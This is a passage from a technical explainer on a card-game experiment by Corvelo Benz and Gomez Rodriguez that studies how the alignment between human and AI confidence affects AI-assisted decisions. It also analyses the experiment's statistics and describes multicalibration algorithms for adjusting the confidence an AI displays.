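In each of the 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65. They guessed whether a card picked from the whole pile was red, once before and once after seeing the AI's confidence. The game then revealed the card. Participants won a point, worth £0.12, if their final guess was correct and lost a point if it was wrong.

The researchers set the AI's confidence for each pile in advance instead of using a trained model. They told participants that the AI saw all the cards in the pile but might not be fully accurate because of unknown errors. Participants did not know how the confidence values were set or which group they were in.

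### Two piles for each AI value

The AI's confidence had 12 possible values, 1/13, 2/13 and so on up to 12/13, which the screen rounded to whole percentages. In a pile of 65 cards, these values correspond to 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 red cards. But the piles did not contain exactly those numbers. For each AI confidence a, there were two types of pile, one with a higher fraction r of red cards and one with a lower fraction, at equal distances v from a:

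$$r = a + v \quad \text{or} \quad r = a - v$$

Every participant played each of the 24 types once, in random order. They therefore saw the redder and the less red pile equally often at each AI confidence a, and the chance that the picked card was red averaged a. This made the AI perfectly calibrated, apart from the rounding on the screen.

An AI confidence of 7/13, or 54%, corresponds to 35 red cards. If one pile has 39 red cards and the other has 31, the chance of red is 60% for the first and 48% for the second, which averages to 54%. Changing which 21 cards the participant sees doesn't affect these chances, because the game picks from the whole pile.

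Using two piles also makes misalignment possible. If every pile with an AI confidence of 54% had exactly 35 red cards, the chance of red would be 54% whatever the participant thought, and no change to the visible cards could create a violation. With two piles, the participant's confidence can be related to which pile is on the table, in either the right or the wrong direction.

### Drawing cards with one colour favoured

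To choose the 21 visible cards, the researchers used Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution. It describes what happens when someone draws cards one by one, without putting any back, and each red card is more or less likely to come up than each black one. If R red and B black cards are left, the chance that the next card is red is

$$\frac{\omega R}{\omega R + B}$$

The odds ratio is ω. When ω = 1, every card is equally likely to be drawn. When ω = 4, each red card is four times as likely to be drawn as each black card, and when ω = 1/4, each black card is four times as likely as each red one.

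For the pile with 39 red and 26 black cards, an odds ratio of 1/4 gives the first card a 27% chance of being red, although 60% of the pile is red. The chance rises as the black cards run out, reaching 38% after seven red and 13 black cards have been drawn. On average, about seven of the 21 visible cards are red, or 33%. The standard deviation is a little under two cards, so a participant would see mostly red cards in only about one deal in 50. Nearly everyone who played this pile would wrongly think that black was more likely.

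The researchers set the odds ratio according to whether the pile was redder or less red than the AI's confidence:

- In the "towards" group, ω was 1/4 for the redder pile and 4 for the less red one, which pushed the visible cards towards the AI's confidence.
- In the "away" group, it was 4 for the redder pile and 1/4 for the less red one, which pushed them away from it.
- In the unbiased group, it was always 1.

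The table shows the average result for the two example piles, both with an AI confidence of 54%.

| Group | Visible red cards, pile with 39 red (60%) | Visible red cards, pile with 31 red (48%) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards | 6.9 of 21 (33%) | 15.6 of 21 (74%) |
| Unbiased | 12.6 of 21 (60%) | 10.0 of 21 (48%) |
| Away | 17.4 of 21 (83%) | 4.7 of 21 (22%) |

### Why "towards" produces the worst alignment

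The name "towards" is misleading for these two piles, because the bias moves the visible share of red cards from 60% past the AI's 54% to 33%. If participants state roughly the share of red they see, their confidence in the towards group will be about 21 points from the AI's, compared with 6 points in the unbiased group. An odds ratio of about 0.73 would have been enough to bring the visible share to 54%, but the bias used was far stronger, at 1/4.

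The overshoot also reverses the order of the two piles. In the towards group, the pile with more red cards looks 33% red, while the pile with fewer looks 74% red. Participants who state these shares fall into different levels of human confidence, and the chance of red is 60% at the lower level and 48% at the higher one. The AI's confidence is 54% at both, so the 12-point drop is an alignment violation.

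The order is correct in the other two groups. In the away group, the visible cards exaggerate a real difference between the piles, so the pile with more red cards looks much redder. People's confidence in this group is about 30 points from the AI's, the largest gap of the three groups, but these two piles produce no violation. For this AI confidence, the away group therefore ranks last in agreement when measured by the confidence gap, while the towards group ranks last when measured by alignment error.

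### How far apart were the real piles?

The 39 and 31 red cards are an illustration. The papers on the card game do not list the distances v and state only that each pile had to contain a whole number of red cards. But two published results show that the piles can't all be four cards above or below the AI's confidence.

Two reported figures are inconsistent with every pile being four cards from the AI's confidence. First, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the best guesses from the visible cards would have been right 73.9% of the time in the unbiased group. If every pile were four cards away, even someone who knew each pile's exact contents would have been right only 73.5% of the time. Second, the towards group had a maximum alignment error (MAE) of 0.20. When researchers calculate the MAE from the piles' true fractions, it can't exceed twice the largest gap between a pile's fraction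 and the AI's confidence. A gap of four cards out of 65 would limit the MAE to 0.12, so an MAE of 0.20 requires at least one AI confidence value whose piles were about seven or more cards away.

Suppose the piles for an AI confidence of 54% had 42 and 28 red cards, seven on either side. The towards group would see about 38% red from the first pile, 16 points from the AI's confidence, compared with 11 in an unbiased draw. That increase is smaller than in the illustration. The gap grows for piles up to eight cards away and shrinks for piles further out. With 44 red cards, for example, it would fall from 14 points to 12. The visible share would still overshoot the AI's confidence, and the two piles would still be in the wrong order.

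Near the ends of the scale, the towards group's evidence fits the group's name better. If the AI's confidence is 92% and the pile has 56 red cards (86%), the towards group sees about 95% red, which cuts the gap from 6 points to 3. There are only nine black cards to leave out, so the visible share can't go far past the AI's confidence. Whether the towards group's average gap was larger or smaller than the unbiased group's therefore depends on all 24 types of pile. The researchers published the data, so anyone can calculate both averages from the participants' answers.

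### The participants and the results

The researchers recruited 703 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were 18 to 79 years old, with an average age of 38. The three groups described here had 301 people in total, and the fourth group had 100. The other 302 people supplied the data used to adjust the fourth group's AI.

For each group, the researchers prepared 20 sets of deals, each with one deal for each of the 24 types of pile. Four to six participants played each set. The test rounds used to exclude participants were identical in all groups. Exclusion rates were similar, between 15% and 20%, so exclusions probably did little to make the three groups differ.

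The table combines the alignment errors with the calibration errors from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's appendix and the answer counts from *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*.

| Group | Recruited | Excluded | Answers | MAE | EAE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 102 | 17 | 2,014 | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Unbiased | 99 | 20 | 1,896 | 0.06 | 0.00030 | 0.055 |
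| Away | 100 | 15 | 2,040 | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |

(The 85 remaining participants in the towards group should have given 2,040 answers, so 26 are missing from the reused data.)

The steering depended on people's confidence following the cards they saw, which it did. The differences between participants' first ratings and the percentage of visible red cards were also distributed similarly in every group. The groups' alignment errors therefore differed because participants saw different cards, not because one group used the confidence scale differently.

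### Are the differences larger than chance would produce?

The towards group's MAE is 0.14 higher than the unbiased group's. If the researchers had estimated the frequencies from the colours of the picked cards, this would not be convincing evidence of a real difference, because each of the 48 cells has only about 40 answers.

However, the expected alignment error (EAE) suggests that they used the piles' true fractions, which are much less noisy. If all 48 cells count, there are 780 ordered pairs, and an EAE of 0.0003 means that the violations in the unbiased group total about 0.23. If they had used the drawn colours, chance alone would produce an average violation of about 0.04 for a pair of cells with the same true frequency. Six such pairs would exceed 0.23, and 72 pairs of different cells share the same AI confidence.

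When researchers use true fractions, chance affects only how a cell's answers are split between the redder and less red piles. If the piles are seven cards from the AI's confidence, the difference between two cells of 40 answers has a standard error of at most about 0.024. This figure is too low because several participants played each deal, and there were only 40 different deals for each AI confidence, or about ten per cell. If people who saw the same cards always gave the same confidence, the standard error could be as high as 0.05.

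The difference of 0.14 between the towards and unbiased groups is about three to six times as large as these standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because the MAE is the largest drop, which chance tends to inflate, but the EAE differs in the same direction. The violations in the towards group add up to about 5.4 and none is larger than 0.20, so at least 27 pairs of cells must be in the wrong order. Chance error in a single cell is unlikely to explain that many, and the odds ratios should produce this reversal.

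The difference between the away and unbiased groups is only 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers expected both groups to be better aligned than the towards group but did not predict which of the two would have the lower error. The experiment therefore compares one poorly aligned group with two well-aligned groups, so it can't show whether outcomes change gradually as alignment improves. Milder odds ratios could produce intermediate levels of alignment. With ratios of 1/2 and 2, for example, the towards group would see about 46% red from the pile with 39 red cards and 62% from the pile with 31. The pile with more red cards would still look less red, but participants would confuse the two piles more often, which should make the violations smaller.

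### Why the worst-aligned group had the lowest calibration error

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the towards group had the highest alignment error but the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups, because its confidence was the same for the same types of pile and each participant played every type once. ECE calculated from the true fractions would have been almost zero in every group, with only rounding error left. The published values must therefore come from the colours of the picked cards, and the differences between them from luck in which cards the game picked.

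The ECE values are larger than independent picks would usually produce. With about 170 rounds for each AI confidence, chance would give an average ECE of about 0.025. The values may be larger because participants who played the same set of deals also got the same picked cards. That would leave only 40 separate picks for each AI confidence and raise the average to about 0.05, though the away group's 0.090 would still be high.

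The experiment's design is better evidence that calibration doesn't guarantee alignment. The AI's true calibration was identical in all three groups, yet alignment error was several times as high in the "towards" group as in the unbiased group.

### What the design controls

The method's main strength is that every group gets the same AI, which would be right 73.1% of the time on its own. The researchers also assigned people to groups at random and gave them the same instructions, so if the groups' average results differ by more than chance would explain, they can attribute the difference to the cards.

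Because the researchers know the true probability in every round, they can also tell whether red or black was the better guess, even when the picked card was the less likely colour.

However, the visible cards affected both alignment and how much participants could learn without the AI. The best guesses from the visible cards would have been right 73.9% of the time in the unbiased group, but only 68.6% in the towards group and 69.0% in the away group. Participants' own first guesses were right 68.1%, 66.2% and 67.3% of the time, respectively. Comparing the towards and unbiased groups therefore mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of worse evidence.

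The away group's evidence was misleading too, though for different piles. Suppose the AI's confidence is 62% and the pile has 36 red cards out of 65, or 55%. Because 55% is below the AI's confidence, the away group gets an odds ratio of 1/4 and sees only about 29% red. Most participants would guess black, although red is more likely.

The away group is a useful comparison for the towards group because their visible cards were almost equally informative about the better guess, while their alignment errors differed by a factor of two (MAE) or more than ten (EAE). But alignment wasn't the only difference between the groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that participants in the better-aligned groups disagreed with the AI in more of the situations compared, which gave the AI more chances to change their minds, for better or worse.

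### How far the game resembles real decisions

In the card game, the researchers created misalignment by deliberately giving people misleading evidence. A doctor's observations may sometimes be misleading too, among patients for whom the AI has the same confidence, as in the example of drug sensitivity and kidney function, but nobody chooses them for that purpose. The game can show what happens when people face strong misalignment, but not how often it occurs outside the laboratory.

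Participants in the towards group also had little chance to discover that the redder-looking of the two piles tended to contain fewer red cards. Each participant played only two rounds with each AI confidence and saw the colour of one picked card in each round. A doctor who sees hundreds of similar patients, by contrast, might notice that a sign they had trusted is unreliable.

The instructions may also have affected how much people relied on the AI. An AI that really saw all 65 cards and made no errors would know the exact chance of red, and the participant's 21 cards would add nothing. The researchers estimated that the AI's confidence was only as informative as about 13 cards, so participants had reason to think it was more informative than it was. All groups got the same instructions, so they alone don't explain differences between the groups. But people might weigh their own evidence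 more heavily if they knew how little information the AI's confidence contained, which could change the effect of misleading cards.

Researchers can change the evidence to study alignment, but this isn't a way to improve it in practice. A hospital can't choose which symptoms a patient shows the doctor. It could instead train doctors to read the symptoms differently, or change the confidence that the AI displays.

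## Did better-aligned groups decide better, and was alignment the reason?

In the card game, participants in the two better-aligned groups were much more likely to correct a wrong first guess after seeing the AI's confidence, and slightly more likely to abandon a right one. The first difference is too large to be due to chance. It is harder to tell whether alignment caused it, because the cards that made alignment worse also changed which rounds participants got wrong and how much the AI could help in those rounds.

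### Which guesses count as right

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a guess as right if it named the colour that made up most of the pile, whichever card the game picked. The right guess for each type of pile was therefore the same in every group.

Because the visible cards were more informative in some groups than in others, the researchers split the rounds by whether the first guess was right, and calculated two "conditional matching rates":

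$$\theta_0 = P(\text{final guess right} \mid \text{first guess wrong}) \qquad \theta_1 = P(\text{final guess right} \mid \text{first guess right})$$

Suppose a participant's first guess is wrong in 8 of the 24 rounds and right in the other 16. If the participant corrects 2 of the wrong guesses and keeps 15 of the right ones, θ₀ is 2/8, or 0.25, and θ₁ is 15/16, or 0.94.

Both rates count all mistakes equally. With 33 black and 32 red cards, choosing red lowers the chance of winning by only 1.5 percentage points. With 52 red and 13 black cards, choosing black lowers it by 60 points.

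### The model and the evidence ratio

The researchers estimated the two rates with a mixed model, which separates the effect of the group from differences between individual participants:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \beta_{\text{group, first guess}} + u_{\text{participant}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct final guess. β has six values, one for each combination of the three groups and whether the first guess was correct or wrong. The term u shifts the log-odds for each participant, so that one unusual person's rounds don't count as independent evidence about the whole group.

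The model is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Software then draws many random values from the posterior. The test of whether θ₀ is higher in one group than in another uses p, the share of draws in which it is higher. The evidence ratio is p / (1 − p), so if θ₀ is higher in 80% of the draws, the ratio is 4.

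An evidence ratio compares "higher" with "lower", not with "no difference". With enough data, a very small difference can produce a very large ratio, so the size of an effect has to be judged from the estimated difference.

The model's use of a single term for each participant is questionable, because a participant who readily switches to the AI's colour will correct more wrong first guesses but also abandon more right ones. With a single term, a participant who does unusually well after wrong first guesses is treated as doing unusually well after right ones too. Two terms per participant could allow for the difference.

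The researchers also found that the model predicts participants' results much better than a baseline that treats every score from 0 to 24 as equally likely. This is an easy test to pass, because a participant with six wrong first guesses can correct at most six, which makes most of those scores impossible.

### The results

The table compares each better-aligned group with the towards group, using Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's figures for the hypothesis that the better-aligned group did better.

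| Group | Difference after a wrong first guess (θ₀) | Evidence ratio | Difference after a right first guess (θ₁) | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | +0.16 | infinite | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Unbiased | +0.15 | infinite | −0.02 | 0.01 |

After a wrong first guess, participants in the better-aligned groups ended on the right colour about 15 percentage points more often. An infinite ratio means that θ₀ was higher in every draw; the journal version reports these ratios as above 100. The standard errors are 0.03, so both differences are about five times their standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because several participants played each set of deals and the model has no term for the deals. But the standard errors would have to more than double before chance became a serious explanation.

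After a right first guess, the better-aligned groups did slightly worse. The researchers write that the tests "do not support" the hypothesis that these groups did better, which understates the result. Evidence ratios of 0.05 and 0.01 for "better" are equivalent to ratios of about 20 and 100 for "worse". The evidence that the unbiased group abandoned more right guesses is also close to decisive by the standard the researchers apply to the gains, although the loss is small.

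Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often people's first guesses are wrong. If a quarter of first guesses are wrong, a gain of 0.15 on those guesses adds 3.75 percentage points to the share of right final guesses. A loss of 0.02 on the other three quarters subtracts 1.5 points, for a net gain of 2.25. At these rates, the gain and the loss cancel out when about 12% of first guesses are wrong. Experts whose first guesses are wrong less often than that would do worse overall.

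In both better-aligned groups, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found types of round where the AI misled participants who had started with the right colour. They suggest that, with more rounds, participants could learn when to trust themselves instead. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gives this some support. Its 200 participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and, over 50 trials, learned to reinterpret its confidence. One group had an AI that was more confident when it was more likely to be wrong. But the task offered no other useful information, because the two sets of dots that participants compared were equal in number. Card players would have to learn when to trust one number over another, which is harder.

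### The best monotone policy was almost equally good in every group

The 2023 theory predicts that misalignment lowers the best result that any monotone policy can reach. For each group in the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how often the best monotone policy would have guessed the picked card. It would have done slightly worse in groups with worse alignment, but they describe the difference as barely notable. Participants' actual final guesses differed more between groups.

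The design kept the ceiling from varying much between groups. Always choosing the colour the AI favours is a monotone policy, and it wins 73.1% of the time in every group. The published results fit well with the assumption that each pile differs from the AI's confidence by eight cards, or by fewer at the two most extreme AI values, where eight would not fit. With these piles, the best guesses from the visible cards would win about 73.9% of the time in the unbiased group, 68.4% in the towards group and 68.9% in the away group, all within 0.2 points of the published figures. A player who knew exactly what was in each pile would win about 74.6% of the time, and nobody could do better, so the ceiling must lie between 73.1% and 74.6% in all three groups.

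A difference of at most 1.5 points in the ceiling can't explain a 15-point difference in how often participants corrected their mistakes. Participants in the towards group had a good monotone policy available, and their first guesses won only 66.2% of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. If they gained less from the AI, the reason must be how they combined its confidence with their own, or which rounds they had to correct.

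### What else the cards changed

Random assignment makes the visible cards the likely cause of the differences in θ₀ and θ₁, but it doesn't establish that they caused them through alignment. The researchers report a "positive association" between alignment and decision quality, and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* describes the finding as a correlation.

Splitting the rounds by first guess accounts for how often the cards misled each group, but the misleading rounds still differ between the groups. Suppose more than half the cards in a pile are red. In the away group, the bias hides red cards only if the pile's share of red is below the AI's confidence in red. That confidence must then be above 50%, so the AI always points to the right colour. In the towards group, the bias hides red cards only if the pile's share of red is above the AI's confidence in red. That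 confidence may then be just above 50%, or it may be below 50%, in which case the cards and the AI both point to black.

The size of this difference can be estimated from the same eight-card piles. The AI points to the wrong colour for 4 of the 24 types of pile: the pile with 27 red cards at an AI confidence of 54%, the pile with 32 red cards at 62%, and the same two with the colours swapped. The estimates assume that participants chose the colour they saw more of, apart from random slips just frequent enough to match each group's published first-guess accuracy.

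| Group | First guess wrong | AI right, when the first guess is wrong | AI wrong, when the first guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 31% | 50% | 2% |
| Unbiased | 18% | 66% | 13% |
| Away | 24% | 97% | 21% |

These figures are rough, and the 66% is the least certain. It would be only about a third if participants had made no mistakes of their own, because the cards in the unbiased group mostly mislead when the pile is almost evenly split, which is also when the AI tends to be wrong. But first guesses in that group won 68.1% of the time, below the 73.9% that the visible cards allowed, so participants must have made many such mistakes.

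The last column is consistent with the small losses after correct first guesses. In the towards group, the cards were misleading in almost every round in which the AI was wrong, so participants rarely had a correct first guess that the AI could lead them to abandon. Participants in the other two groups had many more such guesses, but the losses stayed small, probably because the AI's confidence was close to 50% whenever it pointed to the wrong colour.

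The table also shows a weakness in the outcome measure. If participants always switched to the colour the AI favours, their final guesses would be right in 20 of the 24 rounds, or 83%, in every group. But θ₀ would be 0.50 in the towards group, 0.66 in the unbiased group and 0.97 in the away group, while θ₁ would be 0.98, 0.87 and 0.79. The better-aligned groups would seem to do far better after a wrong first guess, even though final guesses were equally accurate in all three groups.

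Real participants' losses after right first guesses were much smaller than those in the example, and their overall results probably did improve. But θ₀ alone is not evidence of that, because much of a difference in θ₀ can come from which rounds fall into the "wrong first guess" category. Overall accuracy of the final guess, adjusted for the accuracy of the first, would have been a useful second measure.

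### How strongly the AI disagreed

Even when the AI pointed to the right colour, it gave participants in the towards group less reason to switch. Consider two nearly identical piles under the eight-card assumption:

- In the towards group, a pile with 43 red cards comes with an AI confidence of 54%. Participants see about 40% red.
- In the away group, a pile with 42 red cards comes with an AI confidence of 77%. Participants see about 38% red.

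Most participants would first guess black, which is wrong for both piles. Suppose they all then average their own figure with the AI's. The towards group reaches 47% and stays with black, while the away group reaches 57% and switches to red. Both groups give the AI's figure the same weight, but only the away group corrects the mistake.

Across rounds where the cards mislead participants and the AI is right, the AI's confidence in the right colour averages about 57% in the towards group and 76% in the away group. θ₀ would therefore be higher in the away group even if participants gave the AI the same weight in every group.

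On these estimates, the away group should have done much better than the unbiased group after a wrong first guess, but the two did almost equally well. A likely reason is that the away group's misleading cards were so one-sided that participants were sure of their wrong guesses. In the unbiased group, misleading cards were usually split almost evenly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people who start out more confident are less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. The groups therefore differed in at least three ways after a wrong first guess: how often the AI was right, how confident it was, and how sure the participants were.

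### Is the AI's usefulness a rival explanation?

Near the 50% cutoff, the AI's failure to help is part of what misalignment means. When the AI's confidence is 54%, the towards group sees about 69% red from the pile with 27 red cards and 40% red from the pile with 43. This reversed order is an alignment violation, and it also makes the first pile misleading, because the participant and the AI both wrongly favour red. Controlling for the AI's usefulness in such rounds would remove part of the effect that the experiment was designed to measure.

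Alignment can also be poor without making any decision worse. When the AI's confidence is 77%, the two piles again appear in the wrong order to the towards group. The pile with 58 red cards looks about 76% red, and the pile with 42 looks about 86% red. The chance of red falls by 25 points as participants become more confident. But red is still the better guess for both piles, participants nearly always choose it, and the AI agrees.

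The AI's usefulness to people who start wrong can also change while alignment stays about the same. The unbiased and away groups had similar alignment errors, yet by the estimates above the AI was right after 66% of wrong first guesses in one group and 97% in the other. Usefulness therefore depends partly on alignment and partly on other properties of the rounds, and the experiment varied both at once. The experiment gives good evidence that this particular way of making alignment worse left people less able to correct their mistakes, but it can't show how much of the effect would remain if the AI were equally useful in every group.

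### A stronger design

A better experiment would vary only alignment, keeping first-guess accuracy and the AI's usefulness the same in every group. This is possible if the manipulation changes only what people's degree of confidence means, not which colour they favour.

Suppose the game uses piles of 130 cards, and that participants see 21 of them, either 12 red or 17 red. The AI's confidence in red is always 38%. There are two types of pile, one with 70 red cards (54%) and one with 30 (23%). The only difference between the conditions is which pile goes with which visible cards:

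| Visible cards | AI confidence | Pile in the aligned condition | Pile in the misaligned condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 21 red (57%) | 38% | 30 red (23%) | 70 red (54%) |
| 17 of 21 red (81%) | 38% | 70 red (54%) | 30 red (23%) |

If both rows are equally common, the AI is calibrated in both conditions, because the two piles average 38% red. Participants who follow the visible cards always guess red at first, and they are right half the time in either condition. The AI favours black, so it is right exactly when they are wrong. It disagrees with them equally strongly, and they are equally sure of themselves.

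The conditions differ only in alignment. In the aligned condition, the chance of red rises from 23% to 54% as participants become more confident. In the misaligned condition, it falls by the same 31 percentage points, which is the size of the alignment violation.

Participants who always keep their first guess, or always adopt the AI's colour, would be right half the time in both conditions. Participants who average their own figure with the AI's would reach 48% for red after seeing 12 red cards and switch to black, and 60% after seeing 17 and stay with red. They would be right every time in the aligned condition and wrong every time in the misaligned one. Any difference between the conditions would show that people use their degree of confidence to decide whether to follow the AI, and that misalignment makes this harmful.

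Some participants would guess black after seeing 12 red cards out of 21. That guess would be right in the aligned condition and wrong in the misaligned one, so first-guess accuracy would differ slightly between the conditions. A pilot study could measure this difference, and showing 13 red cards instead of 12 would reduce it. The researchers should also swap the colours in half the rounds and add ordinary rounds, identical in both conditions, in which the AI agrees with the participant. Otherwise people would soon notice that the AI always contradicts them.

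The main result should be the accuracy of final guesses over all the critical rounds, not split by first guess. With 100 participants per condition and 12 critical rounds each, the difference in accuracy between conditions would have a standard error of about two percentage points if the rounds were independent. The actual standard error would be somewhat larger because each person plays several rounds, but it would still be small enough to detect an effect much smaller than 15 points.

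## Can the AI's displayed confidence be adjusted to fit the person?

Researchers have tried two ways of adjusting an AI's displayed confidence to suit the person seeing it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez replace the AI's figure with one that is correct for cases where the person has a given level of confidence. An older method predicts how people will react to different figures and displays the one expected to lead to the best final answers, even if it overstates the AI's confidence.

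### Calibration at every level of human confidence

Multicalibration requires calibration to hold within each of several groups of cases. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness, so that a model's probabilities would be accurate for particular groups of people and not just on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez apply it to groups defined by the person's confidence. For every human confidence h and displayed AI confidence a, they require

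$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h, A=a) = a$$

Alignment is then perfect, because the outcome frequency in each cell equals the displayed value, so a cell with a higher displayed value can't have a lower frequency. Real displays only approximate this equality. If every cell's frequency is within α/2 of its displayed value, no violation can exceed α, because the cell with the lower displayed value can be at most α/2 above its value and the cell with the higher one at most α/2 below.

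Multicalibration is stricter than alignment, which doesn't require accurate probabilities, and it makes the AI's displayed confidence calibrated as well as aligned. This holds however poor the person's judgment is, because the argument doesn't depend on the order of the human confidence levels. A doctor's patients could even do worse when the doctor is more hopeful.

Perfect multicalibration also means that the person's stated confidence adds no information beyond the displayed value. If the screen shows 60%, the chance of benefit is 60% whether the doctor was doubtful or hopeful. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this property as its general definition of calibration for a grouping, meaning that knowing the group doesn't change the prediction. The best rule is then a single cutoff on the displayed value, because a doctor who lowers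 the figure to reflect their own doubts counts those doubts twice.

### Repairing the four-cell example

In the example with 400 patients, the classifier was perfectly calibrated, but its alignment error was 0.4 and the best monotone policy was right only 70% of the time. To repair it, the hospital can display the true frequency of benefit in each cell:

| Doctor's confidence | Classifier's own value | New displayed value | Best decision | Right decisions |
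|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 | Treat | 60% |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | Don't treat | 70% |
| High | 0.4 | 0.2 | Don't treat | 80% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.9 | Treat | 90% |

The violations disappear. Among patients the doctor is doubtful about, the benefit rate now rises from 30% to 60% as the displayed value rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Among the others, it rises from 20% to 90%. Patients at (high, 0.9) also benefit more often than those in either "low" cell. The remaining pairs aren't comparable because one confidence is higher and the other is lower.

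Treating every patient with a displayed value above 0.5 is a monotone policy, and it is right 75% of the time. It makes the same decisions as the old best rule, which wasn't monotone with the cells' original labels.

The displayed value also discriminates better than the classifier did, with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.60, because it combines the classifier's information with the doctor's. For doubtful doctors, the displayed value is higher for patients the classifier put at 0.4 than for those it put at 0.6.

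The hospital couldn't do this without knowing the doctor's confidence. Swapping the classifier's two values for everyone would fix the order for doubtful doctors but create a violation of 0.7 for hopeful ones. Showing 0.5 for everyone would remove all violations but make the classifier useless.

### Two algorithms

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe two ways to calculate the new values from past cases. One comes from the 2018 work on fairness and makes repeated corrections:

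1. At each level of human confidence, sort the cases into bins of equal width by AI confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. Skip any bin that holds only a tiny share of the cases at that level.
3. In every other bin, compare the average AI confidence with the frequency of positive outcomes. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, add the difference to the AI confidence of every case in the bin.
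4. Repeat until no bin needs correcting, then display the average value in each bin.

The repetition is necessary because a correction can move cases into a bin that already contains others, and the mixture may need correcting again.

Such mixing can destroy information. Suppose the algorithm works upwards through the four-cell example with bins 0.1 wide and a tolerance of 0.05. It first moves the doubtful doctor's patients from 0.4 to 0.6, merging them with that doctor's patients already there. The merged group has a benefit rate of 45%, so the algorithm moves all of them to 0.45. The result is multicalibrated, but it no longer separates the doubtful doctor's patients, and the best rule is right only 70% of the time, no better than before. Working downwards would have kept the two groups apart. Multicalibration guarantees that a monotone policy can make the best use of the display, but the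 display may contain less information than the classifier's original confidence values.

The other algorithm, called uniform mass binning, avoids this problem by setting the bins once, using the AI's original confidence:

1. At each level of human confidence, sort the cases by AI confidence and cut them into bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. Calculate the frequency of positive outcomes in each bin.
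3. For a new case, find the bin that matches the person's confidence and the AI's original confidence, and display that bin's frequency.

This simpler method works because each case has only one level of human confidence, so the groups don't overlap and correcting one can't affect another. The repeated method also handles overlapping groups, such as patients grouped by age and also by sex.

### How much data the adjustment needs

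Even if the doctor and the classifier are each calibrated, the hospital still needs outcome data to learn what each combination of their confidences indicates. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a result by Peng and colleagues that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed deterministic rule for combining calibrated confidences is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two sources.

For uniform mass binning, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the display will be α-aligned and calibrated, except with probability ξ, if each level of human confidence has at least this many past cases:

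$$n = N\left(\frac{2\,\ln(2\,|\mathcal{H}|\,N/\xi)}{\alpha^2} + 2\right)$$

Here |𝓗| is the number of human confidence levels, N is the number of bins at each level, and ln is the natural logarithm. With four levels, five bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, n is about 6,700, or about 27,000 cases in total if the levels are equally common.

The tolerance matters most, because the number of cases required is inversely proportional to its square. Halving it to 0.05 would roughly quadruple the requirement, while cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% would add only about a quarter. The requirement also grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, since each bin needs enough cases. The formula gives about 1,340 cases per bin, and an ordinary margin-of-error calculation for 20 bins still gives about 900 when outcomes are close to 50–50, so most of the requirement doesn't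 come from slack in the proof.

Rare levels of confidence greatly increase the amount of data needed. If doctors are very confident about only 5% of patients, collecting 6,700 such cases takes about 134,000 patients. The repeated method has a worse guarantee, because its data requirement scales as the tolerance to the power of −5.5. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the requirement by about 45. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm designed for alignment alone would need less data.

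Hospitals also need to know patients' outcomes. If they find out only whether treated patients benefited, the frequencies will describe the kind of patients doctors chose to treat and may be wrong for other patients.

### The person has to answer first

With either algorithm, the AI's figure depends on the confidence the person has just stated, so software that shows an estimate as soon as a file opens can't use either one. Stating a confidence for every case also takes time. Two doctors can also see different figures for the same patient. In the example, if the classifier's own value is 0.4, a doubtful doctor sees 60% and a hopeful one sees 20%.

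This gives people a reason to misreport their confidence. A doctor who wants support for treating that patient can get it by claiming to be doubtful. If many doctors did this, the "doubtful" group would include many patients they were actually hopeful about, and the 60% would no longer be correct.

Honest but careless reports do less damage. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* warns that noisy reports of confidence can affect the adjustment. But if the noise stays the same, the displayed values remain correct for the confidence people *report*, though they are less informative. If a random 20% of the doctor's ratings were wrong, as in the earlier example of careless answers, the four displayed values would become 0.52, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.78, and following them would lead to the right decision 65% of the time instead of 75%.

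A change in how people use the scale is more serious, because the adjustment relies on "70% sure" meaning the same as when the hospital collected its data. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moves towards the AI's as they work with it, so the adjustment may go out of date through use. The adjustment is also based on the average doctor in the data, so an unusually cautious doctor will see figures that are wrong for their patients.

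### The fourth group in the card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested uniform mass binning in the card game's fourth group. Its 100 participants saw the same piles and misleading cards as the towards group, which had the worst alignment, and only the AI's displayed confidence differed.

To calculate the new figures, the researchers recruited another 302 people, who played under the towards group's conditions with fresh sets of cards. After excluding 42 of these people, the researchers had about 6,240 rounds. They split the rounds by the four levels of human confidence and divided each level into five bins. In each bin, they averaged the piles' true fractions of red cards, which vary less than the colours of the picked cards.

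The AI's original confidence had only 12 possible values, so many rounds were tied. The researchers broke ties by adding a tiny random number. If rounds with the same original value fell on both sides of a boundary between bins, chance decided which of two confidence figures a participant saw.

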